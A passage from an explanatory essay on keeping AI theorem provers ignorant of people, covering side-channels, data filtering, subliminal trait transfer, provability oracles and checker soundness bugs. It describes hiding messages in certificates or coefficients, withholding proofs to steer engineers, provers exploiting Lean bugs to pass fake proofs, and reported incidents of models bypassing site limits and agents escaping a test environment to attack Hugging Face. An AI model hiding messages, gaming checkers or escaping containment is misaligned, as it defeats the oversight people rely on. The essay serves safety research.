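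A dishonest modeller could also deliberately pass information to the prover, for instance in the last digits of a coefficient. Rounding the coefficient would remove that message, and resetting the prover after each problem would stop it from accumulating information across problems. These precautions are probably enough for an ordinary control problem like the tank, but probably not for a detailed model of a city, because the model itself contains information about the world.

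#### Explaining a failed proof

When a search fails, people need to know why. Dalrymple wanted the programme's software to return counterexamples or informative error messages for invalid proofs. If the engineers correct the disturbance to 0.7 and try again, a useful counterexample would be a starting level of 2 followed by sixteen disturbances of 0.7, which bring the level to about 6.07. The modelling assistant can interpret the symbols and explain that the tank will overflow if demand stays low for sixteen steps.

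Some failures don't show that the tank is unsafe. If the prover tries the set |x| ≤ 4 in the original problem, a step from 4 to 4.1 shows that this set doesn't work, even though the tank is safe. The prover may also run out of time. The assistant has to distinguish these failures from those that reveal a real danger, or the engineers may redesign a safe tank.

The isolated prover doesn't need to learn English for any of this. A conventional program can often search for counterexamples and replay them in the world model, so that people see only the runs it has confirmed. The prover would still influence people indirectly, because its failures determine which assumptions they re-examine. The quickest way to make a failed proof succeed is to lower the assumed disturbance back to 0.5, and engineers with a deadline might persuade themselves that this is justified. An assistant whose training rewarded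 successful proofs might learn to suggest it.

#### Does the risk move to the modeller?

The modelling assistant has knowledge of people, talks to them and helps choose the numbers on which the proof depends. The checker rejects the certificate if the prover makes a mistake, but only a person or a monitor can catch the error if the assistant writes 0.5 where it should have written 0.7.

Dalrymple's reply, which he gave in the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*, is to confine all the value judgements to the drafting stage, where the AI assistants should be no smarter than humans. Human auditors are more likely to keep up with such an assistant than with the system that searches for proofs.

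A human-level assistant could still mislead people, as human fraudsters do. It could also produce formal text much faster than anyone can read it. Dalrymple had considered the objection that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He answered that good formal descriptions might be surprisingly compact, and that code review works at Google, where at least three people have reviewed every line of a codebase of several billion lines. He also hoped that AI assistants would help, but warned that reading a language model's summary is no substitute for understanding the formal text.

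His 2022 post describes a better way to audit, in which some assistants look for runs that satisfy the specification but that people would dislike. For the tank, an assistant might show the engineers a month in which the level stays near −5. The specification allows this, but the fire brigade might not have enough water. Engineers can judge an example like that without reading the proof, and they can correct the specification before anyone relies on it.

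The limit "no smarter than human" has also become harder to apply. In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that AI systems can already code at superhuman levels in narrow settings. A modelling assistant might be far better than its auditors at writing formal models but no better at judging whether a model is true. Developers couldn't use a limit on general intelligence to decide whether to allow such an assistant.

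Dalrymple seems to have become less worried about such assistants. According to the forum post *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he has grown more hopeful about working with AI systems because he thinks some are already aligned enough that developing them further will more likely than not be beneficial. If he is right, both an informed modeller and a prover that has learned from the internet are much less dangerous.

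## Can knowledge of people be kept out of a trained system?

Removing names and comments from the formulas limits what a prover can learn while it works. But the prover may already have learned about people in training, and in principle it could also pick up facts from the computer it runs on. In *Side-channels*, posted on 12 December 2022, Dalrymple argued that developers can prevent both for a task-specific AI, but he reported no experiment. Researchers have since tested a weaker measure, filtering certain subjects out of internet text. Their models showed little knowledge of a narrow subject until someone supplied the missing text.

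### A deterministic system depends only on its inputs

Dalrymple claims that a program that computes a mathematical function cannot learn about its surroundings, because it has no instruments for examining them. Multiplying 7 by 8 gives 56 anywhere, so nothing in the calculation can reveal where it took place. He agrees that it is very hard to stop all information from leaking out of a computer, since someone nearby can time it, listen to it or measure its magnetic field.

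Training a model is a much longer calculation of the same kind, so the argument carries over:

1. If the computer runs deterministically, the trained weights are a fixed function of the training inputs, which are the data, the code and the starting weights.
2. The weights can therefore depend on facts about our world only through those inputs.
3. Suppose the same inputs would be just as likely in a world with different minds and different physics.
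4. The same weights would then be just as likely there, so nothing in them can favour one world over the other.

The last step is an application of Bayes' rule:

odds after seeing the inputs = odds before × (probability of the inputs in our world ÷ probability in the other world)

When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however clever the system is. If the inputs were a thousand times more likely in our world, they would supply about 10 bits of information, since each bit doubles the odds and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Dalrymple was answering people who assume that a superintelligence could work out any physical fact by pure thought. He accepts that it could learn that its computer has at least a certain amount of power, though he doubts even that in a footnote.

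Dalrymple suggests that in the other world, octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds build the AI, and atoms obey the Bohr model, an early picture of the atom with electrons on fixed orbits. The computer would need error-correcting memory and could have no access to clocks, networks or randomness. The starting weights can come from a fixed list of arbitrary numbers. Dalrymple thought that neither carefully chosen data nor deterministic execution happens by default, and gave CommonCrawl, a vast collection of web pages, as an example of carelessly chosen data.

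The argument covers only what the system can learn, not what it can send out to the people who will read or use its outputs.

### Go, falling objects, proofs and power grids

Self-play in Go is Dalrymple's best case, but even Go doesn't strictly pass. People chose the 19 by 19 board and the number of points White gets for moving second. They also chose the size and layout of the neural network, which counts as an input too. But the octopuses might well have made similar choices, and these choices contain little information about human psychology.

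Dalrymple's other example is a simulator of Newtonian physics, filled with semi-rigid objects of random shapes. A system trained on it would learn more that engineers could use, but he accepts that it might also be riskier. Newton's laws describe our world at everyday scales, though large objects in the octopuses' world might move in much the same way. The random shapes keep information about people out of the data, whereas a simulated door would have a handle at the height of a human hand. Developers would also have to vary the constants, because if everything fell at 9.8 metres per second squared, the system could learn the strength of gravity on Earth.

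A library of proofs written by people more clearly contains information about them. The octopuses may have proved some of the same theorems, since a theorem about prime numbers is true in every universe, but they would hardly have picked the same 200,000 and proved them in the same order. Libraries of verified software reveal even more about people, since they describe processors and programming languages that people designed. Deleting the English names leaves all of these choices in place. Still, a system that learned mathematicians' tastes this way would be far from knowing how to deceive someone.

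The power-grid model fails to keep out knowledge of people, since the daily rhythm of demand reveals the length of the day and two quieter days in every seven reveal the working week. Developers could avoid this by training the prover on randomly generated networks, much as Alfarano and colleagues generated equations to train their transformers. The prover would see a real grid only when it had to prove something about it. Its trained weights would then contain little about our world apart from the electrical equations.

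### Real computers are not pure mathematics

Several readers of *Side-channels* doubted that any real machine is as well sealed as a mathematical function. One pointed out that rounding reveals how a computer works. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A program could therefore learn something about how the machine splits up a long sum.

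Dalrymple replied that most of these details are natural. Early computers such as ENIAC worked in decimal, and every manufacturer later moved to binary, which he took as some evidence that alien engineers would too. He expected at least 10 per cent of alien computers to share even a fairly obscure feature, a special way of storing numbers very close to zero. On that estimate, seeing the feature can raise the odds of our kind of computer by at most a factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits. He wanted developers to filter out one other feature, which varies between manufacturers.

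The reader answered that there are many such features and that their bits add up. Thirty features at 3.3 bits each would give about 100 bits, whereas a page of English contains perhaps 3,000. Nobody knows how many bits a very capable system would need, and it might need few if it could already list the most likely worlds. But these bits describe the processor, and the system would have to infer much more to learn about the people who use it.

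Another reader objected that processors have a long history of security flaws that let confined programs obtain information from outside. Dalrymple answered that a program can exploit such flaws only with something irregular, such as a clock or messages that arrive in an unpredictable order. The reader found this a bit circular. Full determinism blocks the leak by definition, but a single overlooked irregularity could serve as a crude clock. This is a fair objection to calling such leaks impossible. Dalrymple's best evidence is that blockchain programs, though tiny compared with a training run, already run with full determinism because many separate computers have to agree on the result.

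Large training runs use many processors at once, and forcing them to work in a fixed order can leave some idle while others catch up. Dalrymple conceded that simple methods have this problem, but he expected no noticeable slowdown compared with the best current practice, because developers of very large models had already given up some of the looser methods to make communication between processors more efficient. Developers would still have to enforce determinism on the graphics processors, which off-the-shelf sandboxes do not do.

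#### How many memory faults?

Even a deterministic program goes wrong if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. Dalrymple cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. He puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, at 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults in the whole run is then between

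0.2 × 1 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.0002

and

20 × 3 million ÷ 1 billion = 0.06.

For a much larger run, such as one of 100 million device-hours, the range is 0.02 to 2 faults. These figures depend on "device" meaning the same thing in both sources, which Dalrymple doesn't establish. If the study counted single memory chips and each processor in the training run had 40 of them, every figure would be 40 times higher, and the large run could have up to 80 faults.

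The system would still learn nothing about people from eighty faults, because where they occur is unrelated to people. At most, a system that noticed them could estimate how often faults occur. Dalrymple worried more that a fault might damage the system's goals, so he recommended strong error correction. He said he would "bet the farm" that a task-specific AI could learn no virology through side-channels if its developers made a decent effort at determinism. His claim looks sound for knowledge of people too, which leaves the training data as the main source of such knowledge.

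### Does useful engineering pass the test?

On 25 December 2022, a follow-up post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, made a stronger claim about boxing, which means confining an AI to a sealed environment. The post gave zero probability to a boxed AI learning virology from a dataset that contained none, on the grounds that the remaining hardware errors are random and nothing can learn from pure randomness. It also claimed that boxing would not reduce performance.

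A commenter disputed the claim about performance. The author had suggested that a boxed AI might be allowed to know about the human economy, but the octopuses' economy would be very different. Their chemical industry would work with different atoms, and people living underwater would want different clothes. The AI also couldn't design a faster processor without knowing in detail how today's factories work, which tools are available and what customers would accept. A more general AI could also buy the land for a factory, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. The commenter thought that at best "a few extremely narrow slices" of engineering would be the same in a universe with different physics.

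The author admitted that this might be a big concern, but still wanted experiments on how much a boxed AI could do. Part of the confusion came from Dalrymple's remark about slowdown, which concerned only deterministic execution. He had described the data restriction as a real trade-off.

The commenter's exception matters a good deal for provers, because the narrow slices might include some optimisation problems, and finding a bound for the water tank is an optimisation problem. The octopuses could pose it in exactly the same form. Proof search may be one of the few useful jobs that can nearly pass Dalrymple's test, as long as people and a better-informed assistant do the engineering.

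### Filtering subjects out of internet text

A developer who wants a model that reads English cannot meet that test, but can filter chosen subjects out of internet text, which is the fourth degree of exclusion. The best experiments on how well this filtering works concern biology, medicine and weapons, which are much easier to separate from other subjects than knowledge of people is.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), aiming to keep knowledge related to biological threats out of some of them. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the strictest filter dropped any training document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed about 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage of training. A gentler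 version also used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list had caught. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

It is hard to measure what a model doesn't know, because it can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues used questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a separate test, they hid the list of choices and scored each answer on its own. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

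*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect at the developer Anthropic. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data lowered the model's score on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly.

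Choosing which documents to remove was difficult here too. The classifier that did best on artificial examples needed too much compute to run on all the data, so Chen and colleagues tried using it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Models trained with this two-step filter did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues also suggest removing AI research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people or sabotage their work. They did not try this, though it would be the most relevant kind of filtering for a prover trained on text.

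Developers have already used filters of this kind in released models. OpenAI reports that it filtered the pretraining data of an open-weights model to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular, according to documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

#### Removing single words

Removing whole documents is a crude way to filter training data. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which quoted short bits of French, and the model picked up some basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026) use this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue for removing individual tokens instead. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while leaving knowledge of biology in. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the most effective version of their method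 replaced each one with a placeholder.

The largest of these models predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because larger models might have been better at learning a subject from the little text that remained.

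However, the models could still recognise medicine. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as it did in an unfiltered model. Similarly, a prover that had learned nothing about how people supervise AI might be able to tell that a text was about something unfamiliar.

Results on medicine probably don't carry over to knowledge of people, because medical facts come mostly from medical writing, while a model can learn about people from a recipe, a software manual or a shop's returns policy. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. A filter strict enough to keep a language model from learning to predict people would probably leave too little text to train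 it.

### How easily does the knowledge come back?

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for about 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the suppression but didn't affect the filtered models.

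This is a strong result by the standards of the field, although 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, since the collection and questions they used were part of a project that cost more than $200,000.

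In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that further training can undo the effect of filtering alone much sooner. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tried to strengthen the filter by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

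| Method | Tokens needed at 113 million parameters | Tokens needed at about 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Remove medical documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Remove medical tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Remove documents, then suppress medicine after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Remove documents and suppress medicine during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens is roughly one novel. For the larger model, suppression during training raised the amount to about twenty novels, but also reduced the model's knowledge of biology somewhat. Twenty novels is still about a ten-thousandth of the text the model was trained on.

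The results probably differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* largely because the studies measured knowledge differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas exam questions require particular facts. The studies also covered different subjects and used models of different sizes. Exam questions, the harder test, may be more relevant for a prover, because knowing what psychologists have discovered is much more useful for manipulating someone than knowing how they write.

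All of these models could already read English, which made them easy to teach. A prover that had only seen axioms would first have to learn English, and a novel would not be enough to teach it the language. Its developers could still undo the isolation by accident, for example by fine-tuning it on engineers' notes to make it easier to use.

#### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can also regain knowledge without any training, from text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model, and their filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, made the passages much less useful to these models. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. Chen and colleagues did not test either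 fine-tuning or helpful passages.

A filtered language model therefore lacks the removed knowledge only until someone gives it a text that contains it. A prover that takes only formulas as input could not use a psychology textbook, so the only information about people it could get this way is whatever the formulas themselves reveal.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Formal proofs are scarce, so developers often have pretrained models generate more of them. Training an isolated prover on these proofs might pass on traits of the model that wrote them, even though a proof about prime numbers contains no psychology. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pick up another's traits from data unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

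In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, then fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" much more often than before. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found similar effects with Python code and solutions to school mathematics problems, which are closer to what a prover would be trained on. The trait often changed in transfer. A teacher that liked emerald could make its student favour green, and in 678 of 900 cases some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did.

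According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a particular direction. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student model can imitate those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same direction. If the student is a copy of the same model, that direction also represents loving cats. In a different model it may represent something else, so the trait usually doesn't transfer.

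Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues raised one model's rate of naming wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but only to 12.9 per cent when they tested it without the opening instruction used in training. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. But Tang, Anand and Paulo produced the effect with full fine-tuning of a small model in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), and also found weak transfer between different models.

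Tang and colleagues compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students showed more of the trait than any control, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, 14 per cent did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Transfer was more consistent when the student learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a common way to train a small model from a large one.

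Inspecting the data one example at a time might not reveal the problem. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their overall frequencies. In one family of models, this preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect.

Proofs from a pretrained model would fail Dalrymple's test anyway, because the octopuses would have had no human internet to train the teacher on. Whether this matters depends on the student. These experiments transferred preferences to students that already had concepts of cats and wolves. Blank and colleagues found that traits a model represents only weakly did not transfer. A prover with no concept of an animal or a person therefore seems unlikely to acquire the teacher's preferences about either, though it might acquire other habits that nobody has thought to test for. The risk is greater for a filtered language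 model, especially if it starts as a copy of its teacher. Developers can avoid this risk by generating the problems with an ordinary program and having the prover find the proofs itself.

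## What does ignorance add if every proof is checked?

Keeping a prover ignorant of people looks pointless if a sound checker inspects every proof. A valid proof stays valid no matter who wrote it or what they knew. Steve Omohundro made this point to readers who thought the plan he published with Max Tegmark depended on trustworthy AI. He thinks relying on such AI would be a mistake, and that untrusted systems can do much of the work if they must supply proofs. His example is Metamath, a proof language so simple that someone wrote a 350-line checker that verifies all 40,000 Metamath theorems in a few seconds.

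*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) gives a more general version of the argument. A better prover finds more proofs in the time available, but it can't make an invalid proof valid, and its failure to find a proof never shows that none exists.

The objection is right about the theorem itself. If a sound checker has accepted a proof that the car stops in time, then the car in the model stops in time, whatever the prover was trained on. But the prover may also send out other information, exploit a flaw in the checker, or be obtained by people who would misuse it. How much ignorance adds depends largely on whether people give the prover a finished design to certify or ask it to invent the design too.

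### Guarantees that ignore the AI's training

A similar argument applies to AI systems that act. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verify the software through which an AI agent acts and leave the AI itself unexamined. In their proof, the AI is a procedure with no code inside, which may return any action on a fixed list. They show that for every possible sequence of actions, each step satisfies a safety rule

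Π(s, a, e, s′),

where s is the state beforehand, a is the action the AI requests, e is the effect the software produces and s′ is the state afterwards. If the software refuses a request, e is "no effect". Because the result covers every sequence, it covers whichever one a brilliant and hostile AI would choose.

The first part of the proof shows that a simplified model of the software always obeys the rule, and the second matches every step of a more detailed model to a step of the simplified one. Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with four kinds of action. The agent can read files only inside a chosen folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, checked each part of the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. People still have to trust Dafny, the safety rule and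 a small piece of connecting code, and make sure the agent has no other way to affect the world.

A prover could work with an even narrower interface, since it only needs to submit a certificate. But the guarantee would not cover how the certificate might affect someone who reads it. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation from their method's scope because recognising them requires interpreting the AI's output.

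#### Disconnecting the prover

Developers could also train a prover on anything they like and keep it off the network. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including getting around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A prover doesn't need web access to work on formulas, so disconnecting it has very little downside and prevents such incidents regardless of what it knows.

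The difficulty is making sure that no connection remains. Kang and Kim recount that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand. A prover trained only on axioms would not know what a package registry is, so ignorance might help if someone left such a route open. It might also help with the prover's answer, the one route that has to stay open.

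### The provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described an extreme way to restrict that route, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. It is named after Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI searches for a proof. A verifier outputs 1 if it receives a valid proof and 0 if it does not. Thermite then destroys the verifier.

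Yudkowsky presents the idea as a dialogue in which one character agrees that this might be safe, but complains that it is now useless. People in his field, he says, rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. Such an oracle would advance some areas of mathematics by decades, but his own by perhaps a week or a month. The AI would be more useful if it could also suggest theorems, but it would then have much more scope to influence people.

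The complaint has less force for safety proofs. Engineers with a finished controller know exactly which theorem they want proved, namely that this controller keeps this world model within this specification. A single yes is enough for them to go ahead. But if someone later finds a flaw in the checker, the engineers can't recheck a proof that was thrown away, so they have to run the prover again. A no is less informative than a yes, because the theorem may be false, the prover may have run out of time, or it may have found a proof and withheld it.

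The oracle is much less useful when nobody has a controller yet. It could confirm that a suitable one exists, but that wouldn't help the engineers build it. If they want the prover to design the controller, they have to let it output the design.

#### How much information gets out

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 1,000 answers carry at most 1,000 bits. A controller with 10 million parameters of 16 bits each carries up to

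10,000,000 × 16 = 160,000,000 bits,

or 20 megabytes.

| What leaves the machine | Most information it can carry | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yes-or-no answers | 1,000 bits | A third of a page of English |
| A certificate of 1 megabyte | 8 million bits | 2,700 pages |
| A controller with 10 million parameters | 160 million bits | 53,000 pages |

The prover can't choose all of these bits freely, since the controller has to meet the specification. If N different answers would pass the checker, choosing among them conveys at most log₂ N bits. In the water-tank proof, any bound from 5 to 6 works, so a prover writing the bound to three decimal places has 1,001 choices, which can convey almost 10 bits. A large controller can carry a much longer message. If the proof holds whatever the last two bits of each parameter are, the prover could use those bits to hide 20 million bits,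 or 2.5 megabytes, in a controller that passes every check.

Dalrymple's first defence, item 12.1 of *A list of core AI safety problems*, is to limit and penalise the complexity of plans so that they have no room for a message of that size. In a later discussion he considered how to restrict the choice among correct answers. If only one answer is correct, it can't carry a hidden message. If the answers differ only in form, such as the order of the lines, a program can convert them all to a standard form. If that is too hard, the solution can stay inside the machine while users ask the machine only for the next action.

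Most real problems have many correct solutions that behave differently. For these, Dalrymple would like a proved upper limit on log₂ N, low enough that perhaps 2 bits a day could get out. At that rate, 1,000 bits would take 500 days to get out.

Where there are too many solutions for this, Dalrymple suggests keeping the prover's choice close to the average of all correct behaviours and limiting the difference, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose four actions are equally good and the average behaviour picks each a quarter of the time. A controller that always picks the same one differs from the average by log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and one that picks at random between two of them, equally often, differs by 1 bit. One that picks all four equally often has no room for a message in that choice. Dalrymple had not worked out the details. According to one reply, reducing the leak to zero would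 take too much computation, and even a small leak per sentence would add up over a long text.

#### Leaving only one acceptable answer

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a forum post about getting work out of an untrusted AI, proposes asking for the shortest certificate and, among those, the one that comes first in alphabetical order. People can extract it through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the shortest valid certificates are 011, 101 and 110:

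1. Does any valid one start with 0? Yes.
2. Does any start with 00? No, so the first one starts with 01.
3. Does any start with 010? No, so it is 011.

Each question has only one right answer, so the AI has no choice about what to send. But it also has to prove its "no" answers, and showing that no certificate starts with 00 can be much harder than producing one that starts with 01. The post relies on interactive proofs, in which a checker asks the prover random questions, and doesn't settle how much extra work this would take. For the controller above, the method would need about 160 million questions, so it seems practical for short certificates at best.

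#### Who could read a hidden message?

Dalrymple's twelfth problem is that a superintelligence might escape through steganography (hiding messages in harmless-looking data) and spearphishing (tricking particular people). A hidden message does nothing unless someone or something responds to it. Isolation helps here because a prover that knows no human language could hardly write to an engineer.

But ignorance doesn't help if the recipient is a machine. A copy of the same prover might decode a message because the two learned the same things, and neither would need to know that people exist. A message could also exploit a fault in the computer that runs the controller. Writing such a message takes knowledge of software, which a prover trained on code would have. For anyone who wants to go further, item 12.4 suggests waiting until cryptographic boxing is practical, which means running the AI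 in encrypted form so that nobody without the key can read its output.

### Persuasion and silence

If only the checker reads a certificate, the prover has nobody to persuade. Engineers may want to read a proof to learn why a design works, but a program can strip out the comments first. Item 7.1 of Dalrymple's list uses people's reactions to simulated outcomes only to find safety requirements they forgot to include, so training doesn't reward the prover for impressing anyone.

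A pretrained prover, though, can write persuasively before this training begins. It may never use that ability while it outputs only formulas, but developers might later let engineers chat with it about failed proofs. Isolation would then prevent it from manipulating the engineers, a danger that proof checking doesn't address.

Ignorance may help even more with proofs that the prover withholds. Suppose engineers submit two designs, A and B, and the prover could prove both safe but returns a proof only for B. The engineers will probably build B. The checker can't catch this, because it only examines the proofs it receives. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* treats this as a potentially fatal problem, because an AI could steer people towards a dangerous plan by choosing which questions to answer. It could also send signals through its response times.

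Releasing every answer after the same fixed delay solves the timing problem. For withheld proofs, the post suggests trying several AIs and replacing any that seem to be holding back. This requires knowing roughly how hard each theorem is, but a hard theorem looks much like one that the prover has chosen not to prove. People could also decide on all their questions in advance, but then they couldn't base later questions on earlier answers.

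To steer people this way on purpose, the prover would have to know that someone will act on its answers and predict what they will do. An isolated prover has very little basis for either. It could learn some of this over many problems, for example if engineers submit a weaker theorem whenever it fails to prove one, so its operators should reset it after each problem. Making deliberate steering harder is perhaps the clearest benefit of ignorance that checking proofs cannot provide.

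### Faults in the checker

Everything so far assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs. A soundness bug is a flaw that lets it accept a false statement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large collaboration in Lean, describes such bugs as rare but not non-existent. Once a prover can exploit one, Omohundro's argument fails, because an accepted certificate no longer guarantees that the statement is true.

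A prover doesn't need to know anything about people to exploit a flaw in proof checking. In reinforcement learning, a fake proof that passes earns the same reward as a real one, so a prover can learn to cheat even if its training data never mentions cheating. This has already happened with an error in the software around Lean's kernel that made some unfinished proofs look finished. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), at least three solutions from the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet on whether this will happen to Lean itself. The piece includes the argument that there is strong financial pressure to train AI on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat.

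#### Testing with false theorems

GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion among Lean users, suggested including statements known to be false in the training set. If the checker accepts a proof of one of them, the checker must be faulty. If 1 per cent of the training statements are false and the prover starts using a flaw in the checker on every problem, the chance of detecting this within 500 problems is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent.

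The test is much weaker if the prover uses the flaw only on statements that look true. Jason Rute pointed out in the same discussion that a language model may not attempt an obviously false statement. GasStationManager also worried that discarding every prover caught this way might leave only those that had learned to avoid the trap. Isolation doesn't solve either problem, because telling true statements from false ones is a large part of a prover's job.

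#### The bugs of 2026

Rute expected that with a small, heavily inspected kernel and good standards, exploits would mostly disappear unless someone found a flaw in the kernel itself. People found two such flaws in July 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding one with the help of an OpenAI model. Comparator, the recommended tool for checking suspicious proofs, still blocked that one. Ramana Kumar found the other, which could also get past comparator.

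Kumar's flaw came to light through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. According to the postmortem skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar published the AI-assisted disproof on 25 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers released a fix an hour after his report.

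*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), an essay attacking automated proof, cites such cases to argue that automated checking "merely shifts the trust bottleneck" to complicated software. This is true, but the essay underrates the benefit of the shift. Thousands of proofs can share one checker, and fixing a flaw in it protects all of them from then on. The way people noticed the flaw is more worrying. A disproof of a famous conjecture attracts attention at once, but a false proof that a pump controller is safe could go unnoticed because it would look like the result everyone expected.

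A second checker helps less against a prover searching for flaws than against random errors. If two checkers each miss one random error in a thousand, independently of each other, both will miss only one in a million. A prover searching for flaws doesn't make random errors, so this calculation doesn't apply to it. Lean reports that nanoda, an independent checker, did not share Kumar's flaw but had an unrelated one, and that Kumar demonstrated a single proof exploiting both.

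#### What would help instead

Ignorance of software might help more than ignorance of people. A pretrained model may have read Lean's source code and years of bug reports, while a prover trained only on axioms would have to find a flaw by trial and error. Developers can also restrict the prover's output to basic steps of logic, which would block exploits that require a malicious program running alongside the kernel. Lean's developers warn that other exploits survive even when users export the proof and check it separately.

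*OEIS Open* (2026), which tested language models on conjectures about number sequences, used a more elaborate procedure for provers that have to write ordinary Lean. The model worked in one sealed environment, and a clean copy of Lean compiled its proof in another. A separate tool then checked every step with a fresh kernel and compared the theorem with the original. This procedure still requires trust in the kernel, the tool and the sealed environments.

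In item 8.2, Dalrymple calls for formal verification of the checkers themselves. He argues that this doesn't lead to an endless chain of checkers, because people can verify the last one by hand in a system such as Lean. The events of July weaken that answer, since the flaws were in Lean. Kang and Kim note that a checker's soundness is a claim about every possible input, so no number of tests can establish it. They add that by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The chain therefore has to end in something people accept for other reasons, such as a few hundred lines of code they have read closely and a logic that mathematicians have studied for a century.

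### Gaps in the specification and the world model

A correct checker can't catch faults in anything the theorem leaves out. *Who watches the watchers* describes testing lean-zip, a compression program with checked proofs of correctness, by feeding it large numbers of altered files. The tests revealed two faults, one in the supporting software that Lean programs run on and one in the part of lean-zip that reads archives. Neither contradicted the proofs, which did not cover those parts.

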